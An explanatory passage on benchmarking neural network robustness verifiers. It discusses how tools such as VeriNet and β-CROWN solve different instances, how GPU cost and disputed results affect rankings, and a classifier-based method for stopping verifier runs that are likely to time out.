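### Tools that solve different instances

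The middle column of the table shows why a ranking by totals is incomplete. BaBSB solved the fewest MNIST instances, but the other four tools all failed on 23 of them. VeriNet solved the most, including only 16 that no other tool solved. König and colleagues call this count a tool's marginal contribution, meaning how many solved instances a pool of verifiers would lose without that tool.

The marginal contribution can undervalue a tool that resembles another. If two tools solve the same 100 instances and no other tool solves them, removing either one leaves the total unchanged, so both score zero. König and colleagues also compute the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could be added to the pool. Each of the two tools contributes 100 instances when it is added before the other and none when it is added after, so each gets 50.

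Evaluators can use the differences between verifiers to solve more queries in the same total time. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, Neurify solved 915 of 2,500 queries and VeriNet solved 841 when each had 3,600 seconds. Running both for 1,800 seconds each and accepting an answer from either solved 963.

On CIFAR-10, however, the GPU-based tools together solved 2,364 queries by finding 2,262 counterexamples and only 102 proofs, so the totals mainly reflect how well the tools find counterexamples. When König and colleagues counted only proofs, MN-BaB, which had been competitive on CIFAR-10, added little to the other tools, and BaDNB and β-CROWN supplied most of the proofs.

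These proof counts depend on how a study handles disagreements between verifiers. König treats disputed instances as robust because verifiers sometimes contradict each other and some don't return counterexamples by default. VNN-COMP instead rejects the proof if the opposing tool's counterexample is valid. If a disputed instance is non-robust, König's rule counts a false proof as correct.

Different budgets can also explain part of a difference between tools, since tools given equal time may not cost the same to run. At the cloud prices König and colleagues used, renting the GPU hardware costs about 46.9 times as much per hour as renting the CPU hardware. When they cut the time limit for the GPU tools by that factor, to about 77 seconds, β-CROWN solved 2,245 MNIST queries instead of 2,247, but its total on CIFAR-10 networks with the tanh activation function fell from 497 to 198.

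König and colleagues analysed the 2022 competition results in the same way and found that β-CROWN beat the other GPU-based tools almost everywhere, with little sign that the tools solved different instances. They attribute the contrast with their own results mostly to their larger and more varied set of networks. The competition entrants had also tuned their tools to the benchmarks, while the study used default settings. A ranking from the competition may not hold under the study's conditions, or the reverse.

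### Stopping runs that will time out

Timeouts consume much of the computing time in these comparisons and add nothing to V. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, try to predict them and stop early. Their method works in four steps:

1. Run the verifier for 10 seconds and record the state of its search, including the current bounds, the number of subproblems, the share already proved and the depth of the search tree.
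2. Give these numbers to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 200 decision trees, which estimates the probability that the run will reach its 600-second limit.
3. If the probability exceeds a threshold θ, stop and return "unknown".
4. Otherwise, run for another 10 seconds and repeat, using a classifier trained for that point in the run.

Kaulen and colleagues tested this on 11 benchmarks with α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, although not every tool could handle every benchmark. With θ at 0.99, run time fell by 64% on average. The number of solved instances across all combinations of tool and benchmark fell from 13,348 to 13,307. These totals include counterexamples, so at most 41 proofs were lost.

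A lower threshold stops more runs, including more that would have succeeded. The table adds up the published results for α,β-CROWN over the 11 benchmarks.

| Threshold θ | GPU hours | Instances solved | Instances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 325.8 | 5,785 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 71.4 | 5,768 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 48.9 | 5,744 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 5,625 | 160 |

Ten of the 17 instances lost at 0.99 came from one small MNIST network. α,β-CROWN had solved 979 of its 980 instances, so the classifier had almost no timeouts to learn from, and early stopping saved only about a quarter of an hour. Early stopping is most useful where timeouts are common. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark where α,β-CROWN had solved 193 of 500 instances, it cut the running time from 51.7 to 2.5 hours and lost one instance.

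The savings do not account for the runs needed to produce the training data. Kaulen and colleagues simulated the early stops on recorded runs, and trained the classifiers for each fifth of a benchmark on full-length runs from the other four fifths. Someone with a new network would first have to do some full-length runs, unless classifiers trained elsewhere also work there, which the experiments did not test.

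On all ten benchmarks that more than one tool could run, the tools rank in the same order by solved instances without early stopping and at each of the three early-stopping thresholds. Certified accuracy with early stopping is also still a valid lower bound on robust accuracy, as it is at any time limit.

Average run times can mislead when a verifier stops early on some instances. If every unsolved instance counts as 600 seconds, a run stopped after 20 seconds counts the same as one that used the full limit, so the average hides the time saved. If the average covers only solved instances, it omits the time spent on failures and can improve just because the verifier gave up on instances it would have solved slowly. Reporting the total computing time used, along with the numbers of proofs and counterexamples, avoids both problems.
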